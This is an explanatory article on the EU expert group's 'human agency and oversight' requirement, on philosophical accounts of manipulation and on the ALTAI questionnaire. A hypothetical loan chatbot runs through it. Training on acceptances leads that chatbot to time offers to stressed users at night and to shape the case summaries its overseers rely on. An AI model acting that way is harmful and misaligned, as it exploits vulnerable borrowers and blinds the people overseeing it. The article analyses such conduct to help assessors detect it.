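# Human agency and oversight in trustworthy AI: finding, testing and regulating hidden influence on behaviour

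## Human agency and oversight as a requirement for trustworthy AI

Human agency and oversight is the first of seven requirements for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group set out in April 2019 in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the 2019 Guidelines). Agency here means people's ability to make their own informed decisions when they use an AI system or are affected by it. Oversight means people's ability to monitor the system, intervene, and decide whether to use it at all. The 2019 Guidelines are not binding, but the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, refers to them by name.

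Part of the requirement concerns hidden influence, which is influence on a person's choices or beliefs when the person does not notice the attempt, how it works or what it changes. A hypothetical example is the loan assistant, a chatbot in a budgeting app. Its owner earns a commission on every loan that users take out through it and trains it on how often they accept. Training rewards whatever phrasing, timing or flattery leads more users to accept, so the chatbot could learn to mislead them without anyone instructing it to. Neither the users nor the company may ever learn which of these increased acceptances.

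### The expert group and its two texts

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018, with 52 members and Pekka Ala-Pietilä as chair. It asked the group for a set of ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members had nine months, met nine times and worked by consensus. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion and none did, though signing did not commit a member to every sentence.

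The AI HLEG published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December, and more than 500 commenters responded during a six-week consultation. The final text, published on 8 April 2019, had four principles instead of five and seven requirements instead of ten. The group dropped the principle of beneficence, the duty to do good, which Smuha counts among its most controversial points. The draft had listed human oversight and respect for human autonomy as separate requirements, in alphabetical order. The group combined them into one requirement and put it first, although it regarded all seven as equally important.

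The group drew four principles from the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can find out what a system does and why). Each principle supports one or more requirements. The group broke each requirement down into questions for developers, which it revised and published in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. In the draft, for example, human dignity implies that people may make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy, and autonomy in practice calls for informed consent. These steps are plausible but not deductive, so someone could accept the principle and still dispute what it requires of a chatbot.

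The group connected requirements and principles as follows; the short descriptions condense a summary page, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

| Requirement | Principle behind it | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy | People make informed decisions; humans oversee the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Accuracy, security, a fallback plan |
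| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Data protection, data quality, legitimate access |
| Transparency | Explicability | Traceable and explained decisions; people know they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | No unfair bias; access for everyone |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | Benefit to all, including future generations |
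| Accountability | Fairness | Audits, and redress when things go wrong |

Requirements can conflict, and the experts allowed some trade-offs between them. In a passage that Smuha quotes, they wrote that the system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

### What the first requirement asks for

The first part of the requirement covers fundamental rights. If a system could damage these rights, its makers should assess the impact before development begins, ask whether they can reduce the risk or justify it as necessary in a democratic society, and set up a way for outsiders to report problems. The timing matters for the loan assistant because the company can still choose what to reward before training starts.

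The second part is human agency. Users should have the knowledge and tools to understand a system to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to challenge it. The system should also help them make better choices in line with their own goals. The experts also pointed to the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, not to be subject to certain decisions made by a machine alone.

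The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI warn, under this requirement, that AI systems can shape behaviour through mechanisms that may be "difficult to detect", since these "may harness sub-conscious processes". The guidelines name four forms of such influence, "unfair manipulation, deception, herding and conditioning", without defining any of them. The word "unfair" suggests that not every attempt to influence people is objectionable, but the guidelines give no test for telling fair influence from unfair.

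Manipulation is usually understood as bypassing or subverting a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. The loan assistant would manipulate a user if it held back its offer until the user wrote in a panic about the rent. Deception produces a false belief, for example that an offer expires tonight when it does not. In economics, herding means following the crowd, which a chatbot can prompt by remarking that most people in the user's position borrow. The social theorist Shoshana Zuboff uses the word differently. *The Language of Shoshana Zuboff*, a University of Southern Queensland glossary, explains her sense of it as control over key elements of people's immediate surroundings, which closes off alternatives. A loan assistant that never mentions a payment plan with the landlord herds its users in this sense, even if every sentence it produces is true. Conditioning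 repeatedly rewards the wanted behaviour until it becomes a habit. Warm praise each time the user opens an offer might be enough.

The four forms of influence leave different traces. Anyone can check a false deadline in a transcript against the facts. Herding by omission leaves no false sentence, and conditioning is visible only across many conversations with the same person.

The draft's requirement on autonomy was milder. In it, the AI HLEG wrote only that "extreme" personalisation may steer individual choice through "potentially manipulative" nudging. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option. The draft also mentioned manipulation and deception in passages on individual freedom and on AI systems that pass for human. In April, the AI HLEG added sub-conscious processes, the difficulty of detection, herding and conditioning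 to the requirement.

The draft required the user's wellbeing, "as explicitly defined by the user her/himself", to be central to how a system works. The final text replaced wellbeing with user autonomy. Under the draft wording, an assessor could ask users what they want and then check whether the system moves them towards it, although a system that changes what users want could pass this test.

Between the two versions, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU that had 47 member states at the time, used very similar language. On 13 February 2019 its Committee of Ministers adopted the *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019). The ministers warned that machine learning tools can increasingly predict choices and also influence emotions and thoughts, "sometimes subliminally". They feared that "sub-conscious and personalised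 levels of algorithmic persuasion" would affect people's ability to form opinions and decide independently, in both politics and shopping.

The ministers went further than the experts on the line between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation. They asked governments to hold public debates on where it lies, and suggested three signs of unacceptable manipulation: the influence is subliminal, it exploits vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or it encroaches on the independence and authenticity of a person's decision. They also asked for effective legal guarantees against such interference, and for protection that goes beyond personal data. The declaration is weak evidence that the harm occurs, because the ministers cited no experiments, described the effects as "underexplored" and called for independent research.

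### Three kinds of oversight, and what they miss

The experts distinguished three arrangements for human oversight, the third part of the requirement. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought was in many cases neither possible nor desirable. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

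At the loan assistant's company, an employee who approves each offer before the user sees it would be a human in the loop. The team that picks the training signal and watches the statistics would be on the loop. The managers who decide whether a budgeting app should sell loans would be in command.

These arrangements come with a rule that, all other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs. In the draft, the amount of testing depended on the system's autonomy. The change matters for chatbots. The loan assistant has little autonomy in the ordinary sense, since it only sends text and the user decides, so light testing might have seemed enough under the draft's rule. Under the final rule, an assessor has to ask how much the humans in charge can see and correct.

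Human overseers may see very little of hidden influence, because they monitor the system's decisions rather than its effects on people. Suppose an employee reads every message an AI loan assistant drafts, and approves one because the interest rate is correct, the tone is friendly and the customer qualifies. The employee cannot tell from the text whether the customer would have borrowed after a plainer message. Finding out would require comparing customers who received different messages. A team on the loop, which monitors the system's overall operation, has more information, but it cannot tell from a rising acceptance rate alone whether the offers improved or the pressure on customers increased.

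Overseers can be influenced too. If the loan assistant also writes the case summary on which the employee relies ("customer has expressed clear interest"), its influence can affect the check that should catch it. The managers in command are in a somewhat better position, because they can refuse to train the assistant on acceptance without first detecting any manipulation. Read literally, the testing rule covers this situation, although the experts did not say so explicitly. Overseers who cannot see what a system does to its users have little oversight of it, however many approvals they sign, so more testing is required.

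### Whether "trustworthy" is the right word

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decision-making, objected to the whole "trustworthy AI" framework. It responded to the December draft with *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, written with members of a Swiss research task force. Loi, the lead author, and the co-authors asked what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether people are supposed to trust the AI or the humans behind it. They also found it unclear what people would be trusting when a company keeps retraining its model. This matters in practice for a loan assistant that learns from each week's acceptances, because trust in last month's version may not carry over to the current one.

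Their sharpest point concerns transparency. The expert group wanted people to trust AI and wanted AI to be open to inspection. But trusting someone partly means relying on them without checking, so people who trust a system will seldom inspect it. Loi and colleagues concluded that the public's trust is well placed only if a more competent and sceptical minority can do the checking.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The group partly answered this objection in its final text. Smuha points to a new paragraph in which the experts explain that trustworthiness covers the system in its whole setting, including the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use it.

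The fullest reply comes from Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. They accept that the usual theories of trust create a problem for the notion, because some require goodwill, which AI lacks, and others treat trust as only a rational estimate of performance, which makes "trustworthy" mean no more than "reliable". They propose treating trust in AI as related to trust between persons but distinct from it, and using the word for the ethically relevant and value-laden side of how people design and use a system. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, argue that objections like Metzinger's need two assumptions, one about how trustworthy AI relates to interpersonal trust and one about taking the word "trust" literally, and that rejecting either is enough to answer them.

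This reply answers the charge of nonsense, and the loan assistant shows why the distinction is useful. The assistant could be reliable, accurate about rates and never offline, and still not deserve trust because of what its owner trained it to maximise. The reply is weaker against the point about transparency. Hidden influence works best on people who do not check, so a label that encourages them to relax makes the sceptical minority more necessary.

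Loi and colleagues also criticised the group's membership, counting 24 business representatives, 17 academics, 5 people from civil society and 6 others. Slides on the European Parliament's website (2019) list slightly different figures (23 from companies, 19 from academia, 10 from civil society), but business is still the largest block. Smuha answers that the consensus rule prevented any camp from imposing its views, and that members often did not divide by camp on the most contested points. That is true, but a consensus rule also gives each camp considerable power to block proposals.

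### From voluntary guidelines to the AI Act

Other critics suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding law. Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and that in June 2019 the same experts recommended exploring binding rules. In 2021 the Commission proposed the law that became the AI Act.

The Act draws on the Guidelines in recital 27, one of the numbered explanations that precede its articles. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but impose no duties of their own. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* page, the lawmakers call the group's seven requirements "seven non-binding ethical principles". Under human agency and oversight, they say that AI should serve people as a tool, respect their dignity and personal autonomy, and work in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee. They add that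 designers should put the principles into practice "when possible" and that the principles should form a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The recital leaves out the sentence about sub-conscious processes.

The Act's binding rules depend on an AI system's level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels: unacceptable, which is banned; high, which includes uses such as credit scoring; limited; and minimal or none. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first eight bans, including the Article 5 ban on harmful manipulation, took effect in February 2025. A ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, takes effect in December 2026.

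That ninth ban came with the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The same law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit assessment. For AI inside regulated products, they begin in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The postponed duties include human oversight under Article 14, so the ban on manipulation will have applied for almost three years before the Act requires any provider of a high-risk system to build in oversight.

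## Deciding whether an influence is hidden and manipulative

The 2019 Guidelines do not define manipulation, so an assessor has to choose a definition first, and the choice can change the result. The loan assistant will be the test case.

The assistant can read its users' bank accounts. It answers questions such as whether they can afford a holiday, and it can write to them unprompted. When users run short of money, it can offer them a €500 loan from a partner lender. They would repay €590 over a year, and the app's owner would receive a €25 commission. All figures about the assistant, here and below, are invented.

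The example has three versions. In the open recommendation, staff wrote the offer, which appears when a user asks how to cover a gap. It gives the full cost, mentions that the landlord might accept a later payment, and discloses the €25 commission. The version with an undisclosed commission has the same text without the line about the €25. Staff deleted that line after a trial in which 4 users in 100 accepted with it and 6 in 100 without it (invented figures). The stress-timed version restores the line, but the model controls when the offer is sent. Training on acceptances has led it to send the offer after an overdraft, or after worried messages at two in the morning, which nobody at the company asked for or knows about. With this timing, 9 users in 100 accept (also invented).

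An assessor can ask eight questions about each version:

1. Do users notice that someone is trying to influence them, and do they know who gains?
2. Could they find out how the influence works if they tried?
3. Do they notice what it changes in their choices or beliefs?
4. Does it leave them the time and information to think the decision over?
5. Does it depend on a mistake, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear, or giving in against their own better judgement?
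6. Did the company or the training process choose this method because it shows users good reasons, or only because it works?
7. Did training reward the system for changing users, and does its behaviour adapt to keep up the effect?
8. Would users have been better off without it?

Questions 1 to 3 test whether an influence is hidden. Philosophers disagree about which of the eight decide whether it is manipulative.

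### What users can fail to notice

Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal if it is strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak for the person to notice perceiving it. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) accordingly give a narrow definition of a subliminal technique as one that aims to influence people's behaviour through a stimulus of which they remain unaware. In one experiment they cite, researchers used faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt to tell drivers about their energy consumption. The data suggested that people drove more economically, including those who reported feeling nothing. The narrow definition is of little use for a chatbot, because its users can read every word.

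Under the broad definition, a technique is subliminal if it aims to influence people who are likely to remain unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. Any one of these is enough in the procedure Bermúdez and colleagues give assessors, although they introduce the definition as if both the method and the effect had to go unnoticed. Huawei funded the work, so it is notable that the researchers chose the wider reading.

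People can miss one of these things and notice the others. A user who mistakes the loan offer for neutral budgeting help misses the sales attempt. Someone who sees an advertisement matched to their personality knows that it is an advertisement, and may even know that it worked, but does not know that the advertiser chose the slogan to suit an extrovert. Uber has told drivers who were about to log off that they were a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings target. A driver may guess why Uber sent the message and still not notice that it was the reason they kept driving.

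*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging when influence is unethical, separates secrecy of intent from secrecy of means, so people can notice how something is influencing them and still miss why. For example, users of a budgeting app can see that it recommends a loan without knowing that it does so to earn a commission. The assessor's first question therefore also covers who gains.

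Bermúdez and colleagues care about awareness because people cannot try to correct an influence they have not noticed. They do not suggest that noticing is enough, since people who know about a nudge may still respond to it.

### Advertising, teaching and tone of voice

The broad definition seems to cover nearly all influence. Advertisers pick music whose effect few viewers could explain. Good teachers hold attention with enthusiasm and well-chosen examples, and a nurse's calm voice makes a frightened patient more likely to accept an injection. In each case, people don't notice how the influence works, and often don't notice what it changes.

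Bermúdez and colleagues expect this objection and give three replies. First, many AI systems, such as those that compress video, have nothing to do with people's decisions. Second, a technique is a procedure with predictable results, so an occasional lapse of awareness does not count as one. Third, the draft AI Act they were commenting on banned subliminal techniques only if they materially distorted behaviour in a way likely to cause harm.

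Some of these replies help more than others. The point about video compression is true but doesn't address the advertiser example. Requiring predictability excludes an accidental tone of voice, but not one the nurse has practised. Appealing to the law means accepting that the definition covers harmless influence and leaving the task of separating it from harmful influence to a later step.

The broad definition therefore works better for screening systems than for reaching a final judgement, and the researchers' decision procedure uses it this way. The assessor asks whether the system influences decisions in predictable ways, then checks for each kind of unawareness. If there is any, the assessor asks whether the technique significantly reduces people's ability to form their own values and act on them, before considering the risk of harm. Even a system that passes needs monitoring, because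 its effect on users may change.

Under a stricter test, the influence of most teachers and nurses would not count as hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines a hidden influence as one that people are not aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of" if they tried to understand it. A viewer who wonders about the soft music in an advertisement can work out what it is for. Users of the stress-timed assistant cannot work out its timing, because each of them sees one offer at one moment and the pattern exists only in the company's data. Bermúdez and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They doubt that automated credit approval would usually count as subliminal, but they include messages that a company personalises or refines through repeated A/B tests, in which it shows different versions to different users and keeps the most effective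 one.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues go further and define manipulation itself as hidden influence. They say that manipulating people means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. Persuasion and coercion are open, whereas people who have been manipulated learn of it afterwards, if ever, and feel played. One of their examples, banks that aim advertisements for high-interest loans at financially desperate people, is close to the loan assistant. The account is still in use, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users toward an objective hidden from them.

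A test that looks only for hidden influence would miss manipulation done openly. The philosopher Klenk collects five cases of it in *(Online) Manipulation*. In one, a father who thinks New York is dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she cancels her trip. In another, an employee competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion keeps drinking in front of the colleague and offering drinks, and makes no secret of why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists more tactics that need no concealment, such as nagging and threatening to sulk.

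Klenk also has an argument that does not depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car dealer who flatters a customer is not manipulating if the customer sees through it. Whether the dealer is manipulating then depends on how alert or lucky the customer is. Regulators might wrongly conclude that they should educate the public rather than regulate dealers.

Susser and colleagues reply that open manipulators have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. People who know about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. A defender could add that if the daughter could not resist the guilt, her father coerced her, and if she could, she made her own decision for a bad reason. This defence fits the car dealer, who did hope to go unnoticed. It fits the drinking colleague badly, because that plan never depended on secrecy and "coercion" is a strange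 word for offering someone a drink. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) take a sensible middle position in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treating covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but saying that an assessor has to watch for exceptions such as guilt trips.

A second account focuses on how people decide. The legal scholar Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an action manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. Such actions fail to respect people's autonomy and may lead them to choices that serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. According to Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, the dominant view among philosophers is stricter and holds that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities. Gorin questions this view. *Evaluating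 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading someone's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

One of Klenk's cases is hard to fit into any of these versions. Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to Black American soldiers who defected. The Black soldiers knew that the promise was false, and the propagandists knew that they knew. The propagandists wanted white soldiers to doubt their Black comrades, and the resulting distrust led the Americans to withdraw the Black units. Klenk uses the case against the hidden-influence account, but it is also a problem for this account, because arguably nobody's reasoning had failed. Some distrust made sense given what the soldiers could know about one another.

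The account also seems to cover too much. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people often accept what a credible source tells them without deliberating, and that this is hardly manipulation. Sunstein's word "sufficiently" leaves room to reply that a patient who takes a doctor's word may be using as much judgement as the situation calls for. But then someone has to decide how much is enough, and Klenk objects that this relies on an unstated theory of appropriate influence. This makes the account harder for an assessor to apply, but still usable, since few people would deny that taking out a loan deserves more thought than buying a sandwich.

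Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to lead someone into beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers wrong for the situation. A scammer who poses as a relative in need of money fits this account. It excludes the anxious father, who in the original story thinks that his daughter ought to feel guilty and so, by his own standards, is not leading her astray. *Interpersonal Manipulation* also lists pressure among the standard cases where the account fails. Someone who gives in to end the nagging need not believe anything false.

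Noggle has since widened the account to define manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. Giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement is also a mistake, so the account now covers nagging. Noggle defends this "Mistake Account" in a 2025 book, according to a journal's *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) page. The case of the father remains a problem for the account unless someone other than him decides which emotions are mistaken.

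In Klenk's own account, manipulators aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Klenk first called this careless influence and later switched to "indifference". *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "careless" suggested lazy people, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. By this definition, the father is a manipulator if he would have used whatever worked. So are many parents of small children, which Klenk accepts because manipulation in this sense is not always wrong.

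This proposal's weakness is its breadth. It would count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation, because candidates choose the suit because it works and it reveals no reason to hire them. Klenk agrees that this does not look like manipulation. Klenk also admits a risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, which would make the label useless.

To narrow things down, Klenk suggests working out what the system would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this user, and looking for a difference. This could help in the case of the loan assistant. An offer near an overdraft is not suspicious in itself, because people need loans when they are short of money. But an adviser who wanted the user to see the reasons for and against borrowing would write as soon as the shortfall was foreseeable, while there was time to call the landlord, whereas the stress-timed assistant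 waits until two in the morning.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Several of these definitions require intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) also requires it, defining manipulation as an intention to change a decision, an incentive to do so and a belief that one can deny it. The incentive may come from another person or system. The stress-timed assistant has no intentions in the ordinary sense, and its owner never intended the timing. Similarly, Klenk describes how some A/B testing tools automatically install the winning design, which may contain a dark pattern that the website's owner never asked for.

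*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on unplanned manipulation, which it describes along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. To find such an incentive, an assessor can draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the user's state of mind. In the stress-timed version, the offer reaches users when they are worried, worried users accept more readily, and acceptance earns the reward. If training rewarded acceptances over a whole year, the system could also gain by getting users into the habit of borrowing. An incentive alone proves little, because a system with too little data or training may never act on it.

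Carroll and colleagues define intent by a system's behaviour, without implying that it has a mind. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One set of criteria they discuss asks whether the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to establish in a language model. Another approach asks whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An assessor could test the loan assistant this way by having the company retrain a copy on data in which late-night offers succeed no more often than others. If the copy stops waiting until late at night, the original was timing its offers that way because they succeeded more often then.

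Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they were aware of this is unreliable, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For example, a user who paid €90 (an invented figure) to borrow €500 may have avoided eviction, or may only have needed to wait four days for their salary.

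Carroll and colleagues do not claim that manipulation requires all four. Harm is an especially doubtful requirement, because some apparent manipulation benefits people. They mention organ donation forms, where switching from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort.

An assessor has good reason to say that a system without intentions can manipulate, although the question is partly about how to use the word. Users face the same offer at the same bad moment whether a manager or a training process chose it. A definition that requires a human plan would also favour companies that avoid finding out what their systems have learned. Intent still matters for blame, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that in law it separates murder from manslaughter. Calling a system manipulative does not excuse the people behind it, and Carroll and colleagues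 insist that its designers remain responsible. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

### Verdicts on the three loan assistants

The table applies each definition to the three versions. Some answers are judgement calls, and a reasonable assessor could differ on them.

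| Definition | Open recommendation | Undisclosed commission | Stress-timed offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal technique, narrow | No | No | No |
| Subliminal technique, broad | Probably not | Yes: users miss the sales attempt | Yes: users miss how the timing works |
| Manipulation as hidden influence | No | Yes, if the omission exploits users' trust in the app | Yes in effect, but nobody intended it |
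| Manipulation as too little appeal to deliberation | No | Unclear: users deliberate, but without a relevant fact | Probably: stress leaves less room for thought |
| Manipulation as trickery or inducing a mistake | No | Yes, if staff expect users to take the offer for neutral advice | No: nobody tried to cause a mistake |
| Manipulation as indifference to reasons | No | Yes: staff cut the line to win acceptances | Yes: training chose the timing to win acceptances |
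| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm in the AI system itself | No incentive from training; low covertness | The incentive and intent are the company's; high covertness | Incentive present; intent if the timing adapts; high covertness; harm varies by user |

The sharpest disagreement is over who or what does the manipulating. The trickery account applies easily to the deleted commission line, because people decided to delete it, but an assessor who examines only the model's training will find nothing wrong. The account is harder to apply to the stress-timed offer, because staff can truthfully say they never meant to trick anyone. In that case, the evidence is in the training signal.

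The accounts also disagree about disclosure. Suppose the company adds a sentence to the stress-timed offer: "We are sending this now because people who are worried accept more often." If users read and understand it, the influence is no longer hidden, and on the account of Susser and colleagues they are no longer manipulated. On Klenk's account the verdict stays the same, since the company still uses the timing only because it works. On Sunstein's, the verdict depends on whether the sentence gets worried users to stop and think. An assessor who checked only whether the influence was hidden could approve the system because of one sentence that few people will take in at two in the morning.

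Even the open recommendation passes only because staff wrote it to inform. If training had produced the same words by trying thousands of variants and keeping the one users accepted most often, users would not know how the influence worked, and nobody would have chosen the wording for the reasons it gives. The broad definition and the indifference account would then both apply. The assessor therefore cannot decide from a transcript alone and also has to ask the company how it arrived at the wording.

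## Screening a system with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI

Companies can check a system against the 2019 Guidelines with the experts' questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions in the list. Using it is voluntary, and the experts do not guarantee that a system that does well on it meets the requirements.

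### Who fills it in, and what comes first

An organisation can use the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI to screen a system it is developing, buying or already running. The list recommends a mixed team, for example developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers, and allows outsiders to join. The mix matters for the loan assistant because the compliance officer knows the wording of the offer, but perhaps only the data scientists know that training rewards acceptances. The examples of team members don't include users, although a later question, under fairness, is whether the company considered involving stakeholders in the design.

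Before answering the list's questions, the team should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which checks whether the system could damage rights protected by the EU's Charter or the European Convention on Human Rights. This comes first because the seven requirements are based on those rights, and good answers about logging or accuracy cannot make up for violating them. The experts' sample questions cover discrimination, children's rights, data protection, and freedom of expression and assembly. None covers people's freedom to make up their own minds, so a team that uses only these questions could finish the assessment without considering hidden influence. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness, to carry out a similar assessment before they first use the system.

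Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) point out in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* that private companies rarely do such assessments. They also found that the result does not affect the score that the list's web version calculates, so a company could skip the assessment, or do badly on it, and still get a good score.

### The questions on agency and oversight

For the first agency questions, the team has to say whether people could be unaware that a decision or advice came from an algorithm, whether they could mistake the system for a human, and whether the company tells them. Users of the loan assistant may know that they are chatting with software and still believe that a human adviser picked the loan.

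The team next considers over-reliance and the company's procedures against it, then whether the system could interfere with people's decisions "in any other unintended and undesirable way". The stress-timed offer fits this description because nobody planned the timing. But a team that reads "unintended" literally could leave out the missing commission line, because staff deleted it on purpose.

The team then states whether the system simulates social interaction. The final agency question covers the risks of human attachment, addictive behaviour and manipulation. For each risk that is possible or likely, the team says whether it took measures to address it. This is the only agency question that mentions manipulation, and the experts do not explain there how to recognise it.

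For oversight, the team first ticks whether the system is self-learning or autonomous and whether a human is in the loop, on the loop or in command. The other questions cover training for the overseers, ways to detect and respond to harmful effects on users, a "stop button", and extra controls for self-learning systems. The loan assistant's owner could truthfully tick most of these, since managers can switch the chatbot off at any time, but detection is harder because nobody at the company knows to watch the timing.

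A question under technical robustness fits this case better. Teams whose systems keep learning must say whether they considered the system "learning novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". The stress-timed offer is such a method, so an assessor looking for hidden influence should look beyond the first requirement.

### What the pilot changed

The experts had attached an earlier version of the list to the 2019 Guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, more than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of that version between 26 June and 1 December 2019. They could fill in an online survey or share good practice on the Commission's AI Alliance forum. The survey had separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical respondents. The experts also drew on fifty in-depth interviews with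 selected companies.

According to the website of the web version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group responded by shortening the list, removing duplicates, separating legal obligations from recommendations, and adding jumps between questions. It also cut down on adjectives open to interpretation, though "adequately", "undesirable" and "disproportionate" remain in the agency questions.

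Some changes affected the substance. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, a web guide, reproduces parts of the pilot text. In the pilot, a team only had to say whether it had considered telling users that advice came from an algorithm, whereas the final question is whether users are adequately aware of it. The pilot's "human agency" questions were about the workplace, such as how people and the system divide tasks. The final ones apply to all end users and cover manipulation and addiction for the first time. The experts also dropped a useful question about whether the stop procedure ends the process entirely, ends part of it or hands control to a human.

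### Two sets of answers for the loan assistant

Suppose two teams at the company answer the agency questions for the stress-timed version. All the answers and figures in the table are invented.

| Question | Complacent team | Team with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Could people fail to realise that the advice comes from an algorithm? | No. The terms of use mention it. | Yes. In a test, 19 of 50 users thought an adviser had picked the loan. |
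| Could they mistake the system for a human? | No. The chat window has the label "assistant". | Sometimes. 6 of the 50 thought a person was replying. |
| Could users rely on it too much? | No. They make the final decision. | Yes. 31 of the 50 missed an error that testers had put in the repayment total. |
| Could it interfere with decisions in another way? | No. It only sends text. | Yes. 9 users in 100 accept at the time the model picks, and 5 in 100 at a random time. |
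| Does it simulate social interaction? | Yes, it has a friendly tone. | Yes. It comforts users who write about money worries. |
| Could it create attachment, encourage addiction or manipulate? | Unlikely. Staff took a course on fair selling. | Manipulation is likely. Offers now go out at a fixed time, and the team will repeat the test in a month. |

The complacent team avoids most of the follow-up questions about measures by answering "no" to the opening questions. Much of what it wrote is true, including that the terms mention the algorithm and that users make the final decision. Judging by the other team's answers about the same chatbot, the company should not have released it. That team found the problems because it tested users and compared sending times.

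Several researchers recommend asking for more than a ticked box. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* advises hospitals that a yes or no is not enough and that designers should justify choosing one safeguard over another. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* matches each requirement with evidence that a developer could show. For agency and oversight, this includes controls for overruling the system, displays of how confident it is, escalation policies and training materials. This is an improvement, but a training manual does not prove that trained staff notice problems.

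### What happened when people used the list

Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, applied the list to a prototype that brakes a car automatically when it detects a pedestrian. They found most of the questions relevant. To prevent over-reliance, for example, they proposed a dashboard light that shows when the system is ready to intervene. They set aside the questions on social interaction, attachment, addiction and manipulation because a braking system does not socialise with the driver. That is reasonable for brakes, but not for a news feed or a shop's product ranking, which can steer people without any conversation. Borg and colleagues also suggested a separate subsection for systems that interact directly with people. The questions on manipulation would need to stay outside that subsection, because they also apply to systems like feeds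 and rankings.

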